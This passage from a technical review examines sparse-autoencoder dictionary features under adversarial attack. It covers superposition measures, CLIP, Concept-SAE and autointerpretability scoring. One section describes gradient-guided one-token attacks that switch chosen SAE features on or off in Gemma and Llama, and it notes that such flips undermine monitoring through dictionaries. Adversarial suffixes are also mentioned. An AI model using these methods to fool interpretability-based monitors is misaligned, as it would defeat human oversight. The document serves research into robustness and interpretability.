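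Activations in real layers vary in many directions, and a sparser solution with one active feature exists even here. But training doesn't favor that solution if the SAE is allowed two active features. So even if the robust networks have less superposition, the lower error of their SAEs doesn't show that those SAEs found better features.

### Attacked images activate more features

Gorton and Lewis also counted active features on clean and attacked images, averaging over 100,000 images. They expected attacks to raise the count, because an attack that works through interference has to change many features slightly at once.

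| Layer | Clean images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD raised the count in every layer and nearly tripled it in the last stage. FGSM raised it by about 30% in the first two rows of the table but hardly at all in the last stage. Gorton and Lewis suggest that multi-step attacks such as PGD are better at exploiting interference that builds up from layer to layer. The first version of their figure showed a larger gap between clean and attacked images because of a bug in the plotting code, which they corrected on 15 September 2025. In the corrected figure, PGD raises the count in the last stage to 2.8 times the clean count, which agrees with the table.

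Gorton and Lewis trained both L1 and TopK SAEs but don't state which kind produced the counts, and the meaning of the counts depends on the kind. When they compared reconstruction errors, they used values of $k$ no higher than 32. A TopK SAE with one of those values could not have 126 active features at one position in the image, let alone 351.

These numbers could be counts of every feature active anywhere in the image. The last stage of a ResNet has 49 positions for a standard input, so with $k=8$ the count for a whole image can be anywhere from 8 to 392. On this reading, the attack would have made the positions differ more in which features fire, without making more features fire at any one position.

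The rest of the table makes this unlikely. The first stage has 3,136 positions, so a count over the whole image should be high there even if neighbouring positions share many features, but it is 33, the lowest in the table. With $k=32$, a count that low would require nearly the same 32 features to be active at every position of every image. The counts more likely come from the L1 SAEs, in which the number of active features at each position can vary.

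With an L1 SAE, however, the count can rise simply because an attack makes the activation vector longer. A unit fires when its weighted input exceeds a threshold set by its bias. Suppose a unit has an input of 0.8 and a threshold of 1, so it is silent. If the attack makes the whole vector 1.5 times as long without changing its direction, the input becomes 1.2 and the unit fires, as do other units that were just below their thresholds. PGD pushes the network hard towards a wrong answer, which could plausibly make the last stage's activations larger. To rule this out, one could scale the attacked activations back to their clean length before counting, or compare them with random changes of the same size.

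The FGSM column also fits the interference explanation poorly. FGSM is weaker than PGD but often fools ordinary classifiers. If it changed the network's classification of many of these images, the network can make errors without an unusual number of active features in its last stage.

FGSM images had 128 active features on average and clean images had 126, but the two sets of features could be largely the same or entirely different. Whether a "stripes" feature can be trusted depends much more on whether it stayed active than on how many other features became active.

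### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues measured the effective number of features per neuron rather than the reconstruction error. Features with a small share of the total activation add less to this number. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, for example, 21,000 dictionary features were active at some point, but the effective number of features was 5,600.

Bereska and colleagues checked the measure on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. The values they got from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with those calculated from the models' weights.

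Bereska and colleagues also tested whether the count grows with the size of the dictionary. In a small network that solved an artificial task, it levelled off when the L1 penalty was at least 0.1. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, because the SAE split features into finer pieces. They therefore recommend using the count only to compare networks under identical settings.

The comparison with adversarial training used a separate SAE for each layer, with a penalty of 0.1 and four dictionary features per neuron. The small networks classified handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), with two to ten classes and PGD budgets of up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The effective number of features was measured on both clean and attacked images.

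Two-class networks gained features, while ten-class networks lost them, particularly in early layers. Three-class networks fell in between, and their number of features often rose at a budget of 0.1 and then fell below its starting point at 0.3. With the harder clothing images, the results shifted towards losing features. Width could matter more than the number of classes. Networks with a single hidden layer of eight units lost features on every task, but those with 512 units gained features even with ten classes.

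After adversarial training, the first convolution and first stage of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 lost up to half of their effective features, the middle of the network kept about the same number, and the last two stages had up to four times as many. When Bereska and colleagues made the network a quarter as wide, the growth in the late stages disappeared. The relation between width and growth looks very regular, but it is based on only four widths.

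Bereska and colleagues suggest that the network must lose low-level patterns in early layers because attackers can easily exploit them, while late layers can safely add features that describe objects. This would fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues, with brittle textures disappearing from the early layers. But Bereska and colleagues didn't examine which features were lost and gained, so this explanation is still a guess.

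Two details of the method make the growth harder to interpret. One is the scale of the activations. If all activations in a layer become $c$ times as large, the squared error grows by a factor of $c^2$ but the L1 penalty only by a factor of $c$:

$$c^2\|x-\hat x\|_2^2 + c\lambda\|z\|_1 = c^2\Big(\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{c}\|z\|_1\Big).$$

The SAE then behaves as if the penalty were $\lambda/c$. If adversarial training doubled the size of the activations, a penalty of 0.1 would act like one of 0.05, and the SAE would spread the activation over more features. Gorton and Lewis avoided this by standardising. Bereska and colleagues list no such step and don't report whether the size of the activations changed, so it isn't clear how much this matters.

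The changes in the number of effective features are reported as ratios to the ordinary network's count. A network may need very few features to tell two classes apart. If a layer with 32 neurons goes from 8 effective features to 16, the number doubles, but the directions of all 16 could still be at right angles to each other. Such growth doesn't count against the idea that overlap between features causes vulnerability.

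### Whether the two studies conflict

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

| | Gorton and Lewis | Bereska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes |
| SAEs | L1 and TopK, 8 features per channel, standardised activations | L1, 4 features per neuron, fixed penalty |
| Measure | Reconstruction error at equal L0 | Effective number of features |
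| Effect of adversarial training | Consistently lower error | Fewer or more features, depending on task and width |

Their overall results are compatible. Bereska and colleagues would expect adversarial training to remove features when a small network has a hard task, such as a ResNet-18 separating 1,000 classes. The results could conflict in the late stages, which gained many features on CIFAR-10 but became easier to reconstruct on ImageNet. Perhaps the late stages have spare capacity with ten classes but not with 1,000.

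Both results could also appear in the same network, because the error at a fixed L0 depends mainly on how many features are active on each image, while the effective number depends on how many features the network uses over the whole dataset. Suppose an ordinary network has 100 features, uses them equally often and activates ten of them with equal strength on each image. If the directions are nearly at right angles, an SAE with eight active features misses two of the ten and has an error of about 20%. Now suppose the robust network has 200 features but activates only eight per image. The SAE's error falls to nearly zero, while the effective number doubles from 100 to 200.

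In this example, Gorton and Lewis would report less superposition and Bereska and colleagues would report more. Neither the effective number nor the reconstruction error directly measures how far the directions overlap. Applying both measures to the same networks would show whether the results differ because of the networks or only because of the measures. I expect the measures explain a good part of the difference, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

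Neither group asked people what the dictionary features mean. Earlier studies found that people could recognise pictures of a robust network's neurons more easily than those of an ordinary network. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition, which would let each neuron stand for one thing. Bereska and colleagues point out that having fewer features can't be the whole reason if some robust networks have more. They suggest that adversarial training might replace meaningless shortcuts with richer features closer to human concepts, or that robust networks are easier to read only when they have lost features. To find out, they propose training one dictionary jointly on an ordinary and a robust network, which would show whether the robust network keeps the ordinary network's features and adds variants of them or uses different ones.

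Neither group tested individual features for brittleness. Based on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, an adversarially trained network should have fewer dictionary features that predict a class on clean images but fail under attack. To test this, one could calculate the usefulness and robust usefulness of every feature in both networks, then compare the share of features that are useful but not robustly useful. Comparing the total number of features isn't enough, because a network that lost 50 brittle features and gained 50 robust ones would have the same total.

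A network with a simpler dictionary doesn't necessarily make simpler decisions. Elimadi tested this in GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the house, Tom thanked", which the model should complete with "Anna". At the relevant words, 1,196 dictionary features were active in the robust copy and 1,612 in the ordinary copy. Elimadi then searched each copy for the smallest set of connections that reproduces a given share of its preference for the right name when all other connections carry values from a sentence with the names swapped.

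Reproducing 70% of the preference took 512 connections in the ordinary copy and 1,000 in the robust copy. Reproducing 85% took 1,000 in both, and reproducing 95% took 16,000 in the ordinary copy but only 2,000 in the robust one. Although the robust model's dictionary looked simpler by both of the usual measures, the model was harder to explain roughly and easier to explain almost completely. These results are about text, and the connection counts come from a coarse grid that often doubles at each step. Still, they suggest that a low reconstruction error in a vision model doesn't prove that people could follow its decisions.

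### A vision transformer fine-tuned on blurred and noisy images

Adversarial training changes a network throughout, so it is hard to tell which changes in the dictionary relate to robustness. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, made a smaller change to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained to classify ImageNet images. They blurred 10,000 images or added random noise to them, at three strengths each, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each of the six resulting sets.

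They call this adversarial fine-tuning, but it isn't adversarial training in the usual sense. An attacker searches for the change to each image that most harms a particular network's performance. A blur filter does the same thing to every image, so a model can cope well with blur and still fail under PGD.

On 1,000 new blurred images, the original model was right 64.9% of the time. Fine-tuning on blurred images raised this to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3% as the training blur got stronger. Top-five accuracy rose from 86.0% to as much as 92.9%. Training on one distortion, blur or noise, gave little or no benefit on the other. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed.

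To see whether the dictionary features had become more stable, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of the second-to-last transformer layer, with 32 dictionary features for every dimension. They trained both an L1 SAE and a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch so that 32 features are active on average, on a mixture of clean and corrupted images. They then gave each model an image and its blurred version, and calculated the cosine similarity between the dictionary activations at matching patches.

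The distribution of these similarities was almost identical in the original model and the copy trained on the strongest blur, for both kinds of SAE. If fine-tuning had made the features less sensitive to blur, the similarities should have increased. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the gain in robustness may not depend on fundamental changes in what the model represents. They show the distributions only as histograms and don't quantify the difference.

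The result is surprising given that accuracy rose by ten percentage points, and it fits the idea that a model can become more robust by using the same features differently. But cosine similarity could easily miss an important change. Suppose 32 features are active with equal strength on a clean patch, and blur replaces one of them with another, so the similarity is $31/32\approx0.97$. If the missing feature was the best evidence for the class, a model that learned to preserve it would be right more often, but the similarity would rise by only 0.03. That rise would be hard to see in a histogram when many features are changing for other reasons.

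The comparison may also have measured the wrong vectors. ViT-B/16 classifies an image using the class token, an extra vector that gathers information from the patches. The published histograms compare only patches, so they can't show whether the features at the class token became more stable. Fine-tuning did change the model's internal activations. When Gao, Agarwal and colleagues applied the final classifier to the class token at each layer, the correct class of a corrupted image appeared at an earlier layer in the fine-tuned copies than in the original. The effect was larger for blur than for noise. Repeating the SAE comparison at the class token, and weighting each feature by how much the output depends on it, would be a much better test of whether robustness came from the features or from how the model uses them.

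## CLIP's dictionary features when the image is attacked

A small attack on an image changes a vision model's answer by changing its activations. An SAE splits each activation vector into a sum of dictionary features and a leftover error, so the part of the change that alters the answer could be in either. If it is mostly in the error, the active features could look normal on an attacked image, and the dictionary is missing whatever the attack exploits. If it is in the features, the attack works through directions the dictionary contains, including some that people have named.

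In an appendix, Stevinson and colleagues tested this on CLIP, the model trained to match images with captions.

### Passing an attack through the dictionary

The experiments used a ViT-B/32 image encoder, which cuts a picture into 49 patches, and public SAEs from the Prisma toolkit. Each SAE has 49,152 features, or 64 for each of the 768 dimensions in a layer. The images came in 10,000 pairs, each with a clean ImageNet photograph and a successfully attacked version of it. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5/255.

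They replaced the activations, one layer at a time, with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model. They repeated this on images with added random noise.

| Images | Without SAE | SAE at layer 2 | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 8 | SAE at layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 86% |
| Attacked | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 11% |
| Random noise | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 85% |

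The 100% and 0% in the first column reflect the choice of images, since a successful attack needs a photograph that the model first gets right and then gets wrong. The informative numbers are in the attacked row. Write the clean activation as $a=\hat a+r$, where $\hat a$ is the reconstruction and $r$ the error, and the attacked one as $a'=\hat a'+r'$. The attack then changes the activation by

$$a'-a=(\hat a'-\hat a)+(r'-r).$$

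Replacing $a'$ with $\hat a'$ removes the error, but at layers 2, 5 and 8 the model still misclassified 98% or 99% of the attacked images. The part of the change that the dictionary carries is therefore enough to cause the misclassification.

The existing numbers show only that the attack works without the error. The error alone might also be enough to cause the mistake, which one could test by adding the attacked error to the clean reconstruction, $\hat a+r'$, and checking whether the model still makes it.

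An attack that exploits quirks of a single network should produce either a larger reconstruction error or an odd mixture of existing features. The CLIP attacks do not depend on the reconstruction error, but they could still work through an odd mixture, because a reconstruction can reproduce a change using hundreds of features unrelated to it.

At layer 11, the SAE restored the right label on 11% of attacked images. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that SAEs might filter out some of the adversarial noise. But the same SAE made the model fail on 14% of clean images, so its reconstruction errors are large enough to change many predictions. An attacked image often sits just past the boundary between the right class and a wrong one, where a random change can restore the right label. Adding random errors as large as the SAE's own to the attacked activations would test this explanation. If that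 also restored about 11%, the SAE would not be filtering out adversarial noise specifically.

The sparsity of the dictionary may also affect how much of an attack gets through. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests the language models Gemma-2 and LLaMA-3.1 with adversarial suffixes, text that an attacker adds to the end of a prompt. Suffixes made for a model without an SAE worked less often once an SAE was added, and less often still when fewer features could be active. The CLIP results cover only one SAE per layer, so they don't show whether a sparser dictionary would have blocked more of the attack, or how much clean accuracy would have been lost.

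### Comparing active features with random noise

Stevinson and colleagues also plotted how many dictionary features were active on clean, attacked and noisy images, and how strong those features were on average. They compared the overlap in active features between clean and attacked images with the overlap between clean and noisy ones. They did this separately for the class token and the average over patches, and counted a feature as active if it exceeded 0.1 or, in a second set of plots, 0.001.

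The ResNet-18 activation counts did not measure how much the features active on the clean and attacked images overlap. Stevinson and colleagues measured this overlap both as the number of shared features and as the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of shared features divided by the number active on at least one of the two images. Together, the two measures distinguish added features from lost ones. Suppose a clean image activates 100 features, and the attacked version activates the same 100 plus 200 more. All 100 original features are shared, but the Jaccard similarity is only $100/300\approx0.33$. If the attack instead replaced 50 of the 100 features with 50 others, the Jaccard similarity would again be $50/150\approx0.33$, but the number of shared features would fall to 50.

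CLIP still labels 98% of the noisy baseline images correctly, so a feature that changes as much under noise as under attack is unlikely to explain the wrong label. For a fair comparison, the noise has to be about as large as the attack, and using the same cap on each pixel doesn't guarantee that. Noise drawn uniformly between −0.02 and 0.02 has only about 58% ($1/\sqrt3$) of the $\ell_2$ length of an attack that moves every pixel to the limit, so some of the extra change under attack could come from size alone.

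Stevinson and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and offer the plots to guide later work. The plots are also weak evidence about any single concept. The counts across the patches of one image run into the thousands, so a feature for "dog ears" could switch off without visibly changing a histogram. The attacks also targeted the label rather than the features, so a feature that stays the same may be stable, or the attacker may have had no reason to change it.

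*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) compared SAE activations on ordinary ImageNet images with those on several sets of naturally misleading images. These included typographic attacks, in which written words in the picture mislead the model, and objects against complex backgrounds. The misleading images activated features that are normally inactive, and the study attributes the models' errors to this long tail of specialised features. However, the shift is not evidence that the features are brittle, because a feature that responds to writing should fire when a photograph contains a word.

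### Attacks on chosen features in language models

The direct way to test a feature's stability is to attack that feature. Li and colleagues did this for SAEs of language models in their EACL 2026 paper, but all their results are about text.

The attacker can replace or add only one token. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to move the dictionary activations away from their original values, and in a targeted attack, to make them resemble those of an unrelated text. Either kind of attack can target the whole set of active features or one chosen feature.

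For attacks on the whole set, the measure of success is the overlap between the $k$ most active features on two texts:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k}.$$

$I_k(z)$ is the set of the $k$ strongest features in $z$, where $k$ is the number of features active on the target text. An attack on a single feature succeeds if it switches that feature from inactive to active or the reverse.

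PGD can't be used directly on text, because words don't change in small steps. Li and colleagues instead adapted greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method for finding adversarial prompts. In each round, GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacement tokens are promising, tries a batch of them and keeps the best one. An inactive feature has no gradient, so the search uses the feature's value before the SAE sets small values to zero. The search ran for 10 to 30 rounds, with 300 promising tokens at each position.

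The main tests covered Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B on four sets of short texts, with 200 pairs of unrelated texts for each model and set. For Gemma2-9B on harmful requests, changing one token could nearly double the overlap with an unrelated text. Untargeted attacks cut the overlap with the original text to roughly 20–30%. Attacks on single features succeeded for over 60% of the chosen features, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. The other models and texts showed similar trends.

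When Li and colleagues chose the features with the lowest activation on a text, no one-token change could activate them. They attributed this to dead units, which never activate on any input. For targeted attacks, they chose features that were active on one of the two texts and silent on the other, so every chosen feature was known to be able to change. The success rates for targeted attacks are therefore a fairer guide to working features, but not to a dictionary as a whole.

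Li and colleagues also asked another language model to make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym so that the meaning stayed nearly the same. On average, the overlap between the strongest features of the new and original texts fell to between 66.2% and 73.4%, but none of the chosen single features switched on or off. Those features changed only when someone searched for a token that would change them. In this way they resemble brittle patterns in images, which survive ordinary variation but not an attack.

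### Whether the model changed or only the SAE's reading of it

A dictionary feature can switch off under attack for two reasons. The model's own representation may have changed so that it effectively no longer encodes the dog's ears. Or the model may represent the ears almost as before, and only the SAE's output changes significantly. The second problem is bad for anyone who monitors a model through its dictionary, but it wouldn't show that the model relies on a brittle pattern.

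The SAE's final step can switch a feature from silent to active when the activation moves only slightly. Suppose an activation vector has length 100 and a feature's encoder row has length 1. On a clean text, their dot product is 9.9, just below the feature's threshold of 10. Moving the activation by 0.2 in the row's direction, or 0.2% of its length, raises the dot product to 10.1. With an ordinary ReLU and a bias of −10, the feature would rise only from 0 to 0.1. The Gemma SAEs use JumpReLU, which sets values below the threshold to zero and leaves higher ones unchanged, so the feature would jump from 0 to 10.1. The Llama SAE uses TopK, which causes a similar jump when a feature enters the top $k$. A test that checks only whether a feature is silent or active counts all these changes as successes.

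To find out whether the models themselves had changed, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activations for each dataset. A linear probe is a simple classifier that detects one property. Here the property was whether a prompt was harmful, whether a news title was about business, whether a text was positive, or whether its subject was the arts. Each probe classified at least 90% of the original texts correctly. They then ran each probe on 600 attacked texts. The share of texts on which it missed the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and in four of the twelve cases it didn't rise.

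Li and colleagues conclude from this that the attacks do not notably affect the model's activations, but the evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A probe for harmfulness measures one broad property, and the activation can change a lot in other directions without changing the probe's output. Many of the features that changed presumably represented something more specific. For example, a request could remain clearly harmful after a new token changed its topic from explosives to poison, and a feature for explosives should then switch off.

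The comparison is also uneven because the attack targeted the SAE, not the probe. An attack designed to fool the probe might succeed just as often. To show that dictionary features are more fragile than the model's own representation, one would have to attack a probe and a feature for the same concept with the same budget. If both failed equally often, the weakness would probably be in the activations.

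Text poses a further difficulty because readers can see a changed token. Li and colleagues assume that a small edit causes a proportionally small change in meaning, but inserting "not" can reverse a sentence. One token is also 5–10% of a prompt of 10 to 20 tokens. Unlike the synonym test, the adversarial attacks don't control for changes in meaning.

### The missing test for images

Images would avoid the problem with meaning. A change of 8/255 to each pixel leaves the picture looking the same, so if a feature for dog ears switches off, a change in the picture's content can't explain it. Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for a vision SAE, with chosen features, a stated limit on pixel changes and a success rate. *SALVE* optimises an image to activate a chosen feature, but it starts from random noise and aims for a recognisable picture.

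The earlier arithmetic for weighted sums of pixels suggests that such attacks would often work. If a feature's value before the threshold changes on average by $g$ for each unit of change in one of the 150,528 numbers of an ImageNet input, an attack with a budget of 0.02 can raise the value by about

$$0.02\times150{,}528\times g\approx3{,}011\,g.$$

An average sensitivity of 0.00033 is therefore enough to raise it by 1. This estimate assumes the model is linear around the image, which is only approximately true, and how large an increase of 1 is depends on the feature. The search is also much easier than with text, because pixels change continuously and PGD can follow the gradient directly.

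A successful attack on an image would be harder to interpret in one respect, because an attack on one feature of a vision model may also shift much of the rest of its representation. In the CLIP experiment, the representation had certainly moved, since the model's answer changed from right to wrong. It would help to record how far the activations moved and whether the label changed, and to attack a probe for the same concept in the same way. A preliminary project, *analysing adversarial attacks with linear probing*, trained probes for basic concepts on CLIP-based classifiers to study attacks, but its analysis is qualitative.

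The opposite test exists for images. Klotz (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute and tested whether the matching dictionary features change with it. A feature that passes could still change when its concept stays the same, which an attack would reveal.

### Named concepts in Concept-SAE

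The closest published results for images come from Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*. Their method combines an SAE with a set of concepts that people choose in advance, such as "beard" or "eyes". A vision-language model decides whether each concept is present in a training image, and a segmentation model marks where it is. The encoder then learns to predict both from the activations of the vision model, with the loss

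$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_1\|S-s\|_2^2+\lambda_2\|M-m\|_2^2+\lambda_3\|W_{\text{merge}}\|_1.$$

$S$ and $M$ are the labels and masks from the other models, and $s$ and $m$ are the predictions, with each concept score in $s$ between 0 and 1. The last term encourages each concept to use few channels or patches. Another 36 units learn without labels, as in an ordinary SAE, to capture what the concepts leave out.

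Because the concepts are named in advance, their scores are much closer to probes than to dictionary features. Ding and colleagues report how the concept scores behave under attack, but not how the 36 unlabelled units do. Results for those units would be more relevant to ordinary dictionaries.

They attacked a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/32 with FGSM, the one-step attack, on ImageNet and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the models had to classify by gender. The attacks targeted the models' classification, not the concept scores. Ding and colleagues measured the entropy of the scores, which is high when they are close to 0.5 and low when they are close to 0 or 1. They also calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance between the scores on clean and attacked images, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. These are the results for the ViT:

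| Layer | CelebA entropy, clean | CelebA entropy, attacked | CelebA distance | ImageNet entropy, clean | ImageNet entropy, attacked | ImageNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.249 | 0.320 | 0.178 | 0.225 | 0.171 | 0.070 |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.353 | 0.137 | 0.210 | 0.170 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.223 | 0.379 | 0.225 | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.067 |
| 6 | 0.216 | 0.346 | 0.160 | 0.180 | 0.187 | 0.052 |
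| 8 | 0.197 | 0.291 | 0.129 | 0.163 | 0.174 | 0.051 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.256 | 0.121 | 0.158 | 0.165 | 0.053 |
| 11 | 0.208 | 0.284 | 0.119 | 0.166 | 0.192 | 0.048 |

On CelebA, the attack made the scores less certain (higher in entropy) at every layer. On ImageNet, it made them more certain at layers 0 and 2 and slightly less certain after that. Ding and colleagues write at one point that entropy is higher on attacked images in every layer, which doesn't match their ImageNet results at layers 0 and 2, though they later describe both effects. They also use the entropy to detect attacked images.

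Entropy is a poor measure of whether a concept survived an attack. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for "beard" have the same entropy, so an attack that moved the score from 0.9 (present) to 0.1 (absent) would leave the entropy unchanged. The Jensen–Shannon distance would increase, but Ding and colleagues give no figure for random noise of the same size, so it is hard to tell whether a distance of 0.05 or 0.2 is large.

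The distance also doesn't track the model's accuracy. The ViT's concept scores moved two to three times as far on CelebA as on ImageNet, yet it still classified 70.05% of the attacked CelebA images correctly, compared with only 11.78% of the attacked ImageNet images. The two datasets have different concepts and numbers of classes, so the distances may not be on the same scale. Still, the scores for named concepts can evidently shift a lot without the model giving a wrong answer.

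Ding and colleagues then used the distances to predict which layers were most vulnerable. They retrained one layer at a time for two epochs on a mixture of clean and attacked images, keeping the others fixed. If the concept scores reflect real changes in the model, retraining the layers with the largest distances should help most. The results largely fit this prediction. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between a layer's distance and the gain in accuracy under attack from retraining it ranges from 0.79 to 0.94.

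This is some evidence that the shifts come from the model and not just from the concept encoder, because if the encoder were misreading a stable model, the shifts probably wouldn't be larger in the layers where retraining helps more. The evidence is limited because each correlation rests on only six or seven layers. Depth could also explain part of each correlation. In the ResNet on CelebA, for example, the distances increase steadily from early to late layers, and the gains increase almost as steadily. FGSM is also a weak attack, so a layer retrained on FGSM images may still fail under PGD.

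Editing the concept scores also changes the output. Ding and colleagues set the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to 1 for men whom the models had classified as women, and to 0 for women classified as men. They then generated new activations from the edited scores and passed these to the rest of the model. Both edits corrected predictions, though in the ViT they did so mainly at deeper layers.

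A model can become more accurate under attack without its concept scores becoming much more stable. In the ResNet on CelebA, retraining layer 17 raised accuracy on attacked images from 39.75% to 68.08%, the largest gain from any single layer, but the distance between the layer's concept scores on clean and attacked images hardly changed, from 0.109 to 0.106. Retraining layer 5 nearly halved that layer's distance, from 0.066 to 0.035, but gained only about half as much accuracy. The retrained layer 17 may give the classifier other evidence that the attack disturbs less, while "beard" and the other named concepts remain about as easy to disturb as before.

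## Whether people recognise what vision dictionary features respond to

Ordinary dictionary features get their names only after training, unlike the concepts in Concept-SAE. Researchers test these names by checking whether they predict the feature's activations on new images, or by editing the image or the feature and seeing whether the result fits the name. Both kinds of test show that some names are accurate on ordinary photographs, but not whether a small adversarial change to an image could make the feature fire on something that doesn't fit its name.

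### Scoring a name by its predictions

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the autointerpretability score, a test from research on language models, to images. It rates a name by how well a language model that knows only the name can predict the feature's activations. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of image patches.
2. Cut each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe the textures, shapes and colours in each square.
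3. Find the ten images that activate a feature most. Show a language model the captions from five of them, along with the feature's activation in each square (a whole number from 0 to 10), and ask what makes the feature fire. Its answer is the name.
4. Give the language model this name and the captions from the other five images and five random ones. Have it predict the activation in each square.
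5. Correlate the 160 predictions $p_i$ with the true activations $t_i$:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)(t_i-\bar t)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (t_i-\bar t)^2}}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. In one example, the language model described a feature as responding to green vegetation. It predicted 9 for a patch of grass whose true value was 5, and 0 for a patch of water whose true value was 2. The score was still 0.76, because correlation ignores differences in scale. The description scored well even though one of the patches used to choose it showed blue sky with clouds and had an activation of 6, as high as that of a leaf.

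Chiaburu and colleagues tested DINOv2, SigLIP (which is trained on images and text) and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT). They used bird photographs from CUB, 100 ImageNet classes and object photographs from Caltech 101. For each pair of model and dataset, they trained three kinds of SAE with 12,288 features and scored about 200 strongly active features. One kind uses matching pursuit, which picks the best-fitting feature, subtracts its contribution and repeats this 100 times.

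| SAE | Features active per patch | Largest overlap between two directions | Range of mean scores | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | about 6,100 | 0.21–0.31 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.26 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.75–1.00 | 0.02–0.16 | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | up to 100 | 0.84–0.99 | 0.28–0.43 | 0.35 |

The L1 and TopK SAEs were hardly sparse, with several times more active features than the 384 or 768 dimensions of the activations they reconstructed. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about the usual TopK SAE with 32 active features. The only kind that was really sparse had the best average score.

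Two checks suggest that the score measures something real. Shuffling the captions lowered it from 0.354 to −0.014 in one combination. On DINOv2's last layer with bird photographs, L1 features scored 0.35 and the model's own neurons 0.28, so the dictionary helped somewhat. But the score also depends on the language model. With the same SAE, the smallest language model tested gave a score of only 0.20.

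To compare the score with human judgement, Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the answers of 16. For each of two features, participants saw where it fired in five images, described what it responded to, and predicted its activation in ten more images on a scale from 0 to 2. Most recognised the features as "branches" and "water". Their predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.51 and 0.63 on average, compared with 0.66 and 0.88 for the language model, which received only captions.

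For each image, the researchers also compared how well people and the language model had predicted the activations. The two scores correlated at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87) over 14 images, leaving out six in which the feature did not activate anywhere. This evidence is encouraging but thin. Both features were among the most active ones and had obvious names, so we can't tell from this study whether people would also be baffled by features with low scores. Branches and water are also background in photographs of birds, the kind of cue that workers for Salient ImageNet often marked as spurious.

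### Why the usual metrics disagree

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the autointerpretability score with six standard metrics across all 27 combinations of model, dataset and SAE. Only three of the 21 pairs of metrics had a correlation above 0.6 or below −0.6, and none of the three included the autointerpretability score. They conclude that no single metric of this kind can verify that a vision SAE is interpretable. The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlations are weak partly because of how the researchers calculated the metrics and trained the SAEs.

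One metric, the monosemanticity score, is meant to be high when a feature fires on similar images. For a feature with activation $a_i$ on image $i$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, they calculated

$$\text{MS}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne l} a_i\,a_l\,S_{il},$$

where $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$, which is at most 1. The sum runs over all pairs of images, including those on which the feature is silent. A feature that fires at full strength on 1% of the images, all of them nearly identical whales, scores at most about $0.01^2=0.0001$. A feature that fires on everything can score far higher. In all nine pairs of model and dataset, the L1 SAE had the highest monosemanticity score and the matching pursuit SAE the lowest, which is exactly the order of how many features they keep active. It is no surprise that this metric doesn't track how well a feature can be named.

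On all three datasets, the largest overlap between directions in the L1 dictionaries was 0.2111 for both ViT and SigLIP, and 0.3146 for DINOv2, which has fewer dimensions. The six ViT and SigLIP dictionaries were trained separately and should not agree this closely. Both values are close to the largest overlap expected among 12,288 random directions, which is roughly 0.2 in 768 dimensions and 0.3 in 384. Most likely, training barely moved the directions from a shared random start, which is possible because thousands of active features can reconstruct almost anything.

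This would also explain why the least sparse SAEs had the smallest overlap between feature directions. That result surprised Chiaburu and colleagues, because in theory sparse codes should go with directions that are nearly at right angles. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles without any training. If this explanation is correct, features with almost random directions had an average autointerpretability score of 0.26.

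### Comparisons with random baselines

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this in language models by forcing each SAE direction to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A language model then named the features and predicted which texts would activate them. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE. The constraint still leaves considerable room for learning, since a direction of length 1 can have a learned part of length up to 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point ($0.8^2+0.6^2=1$).

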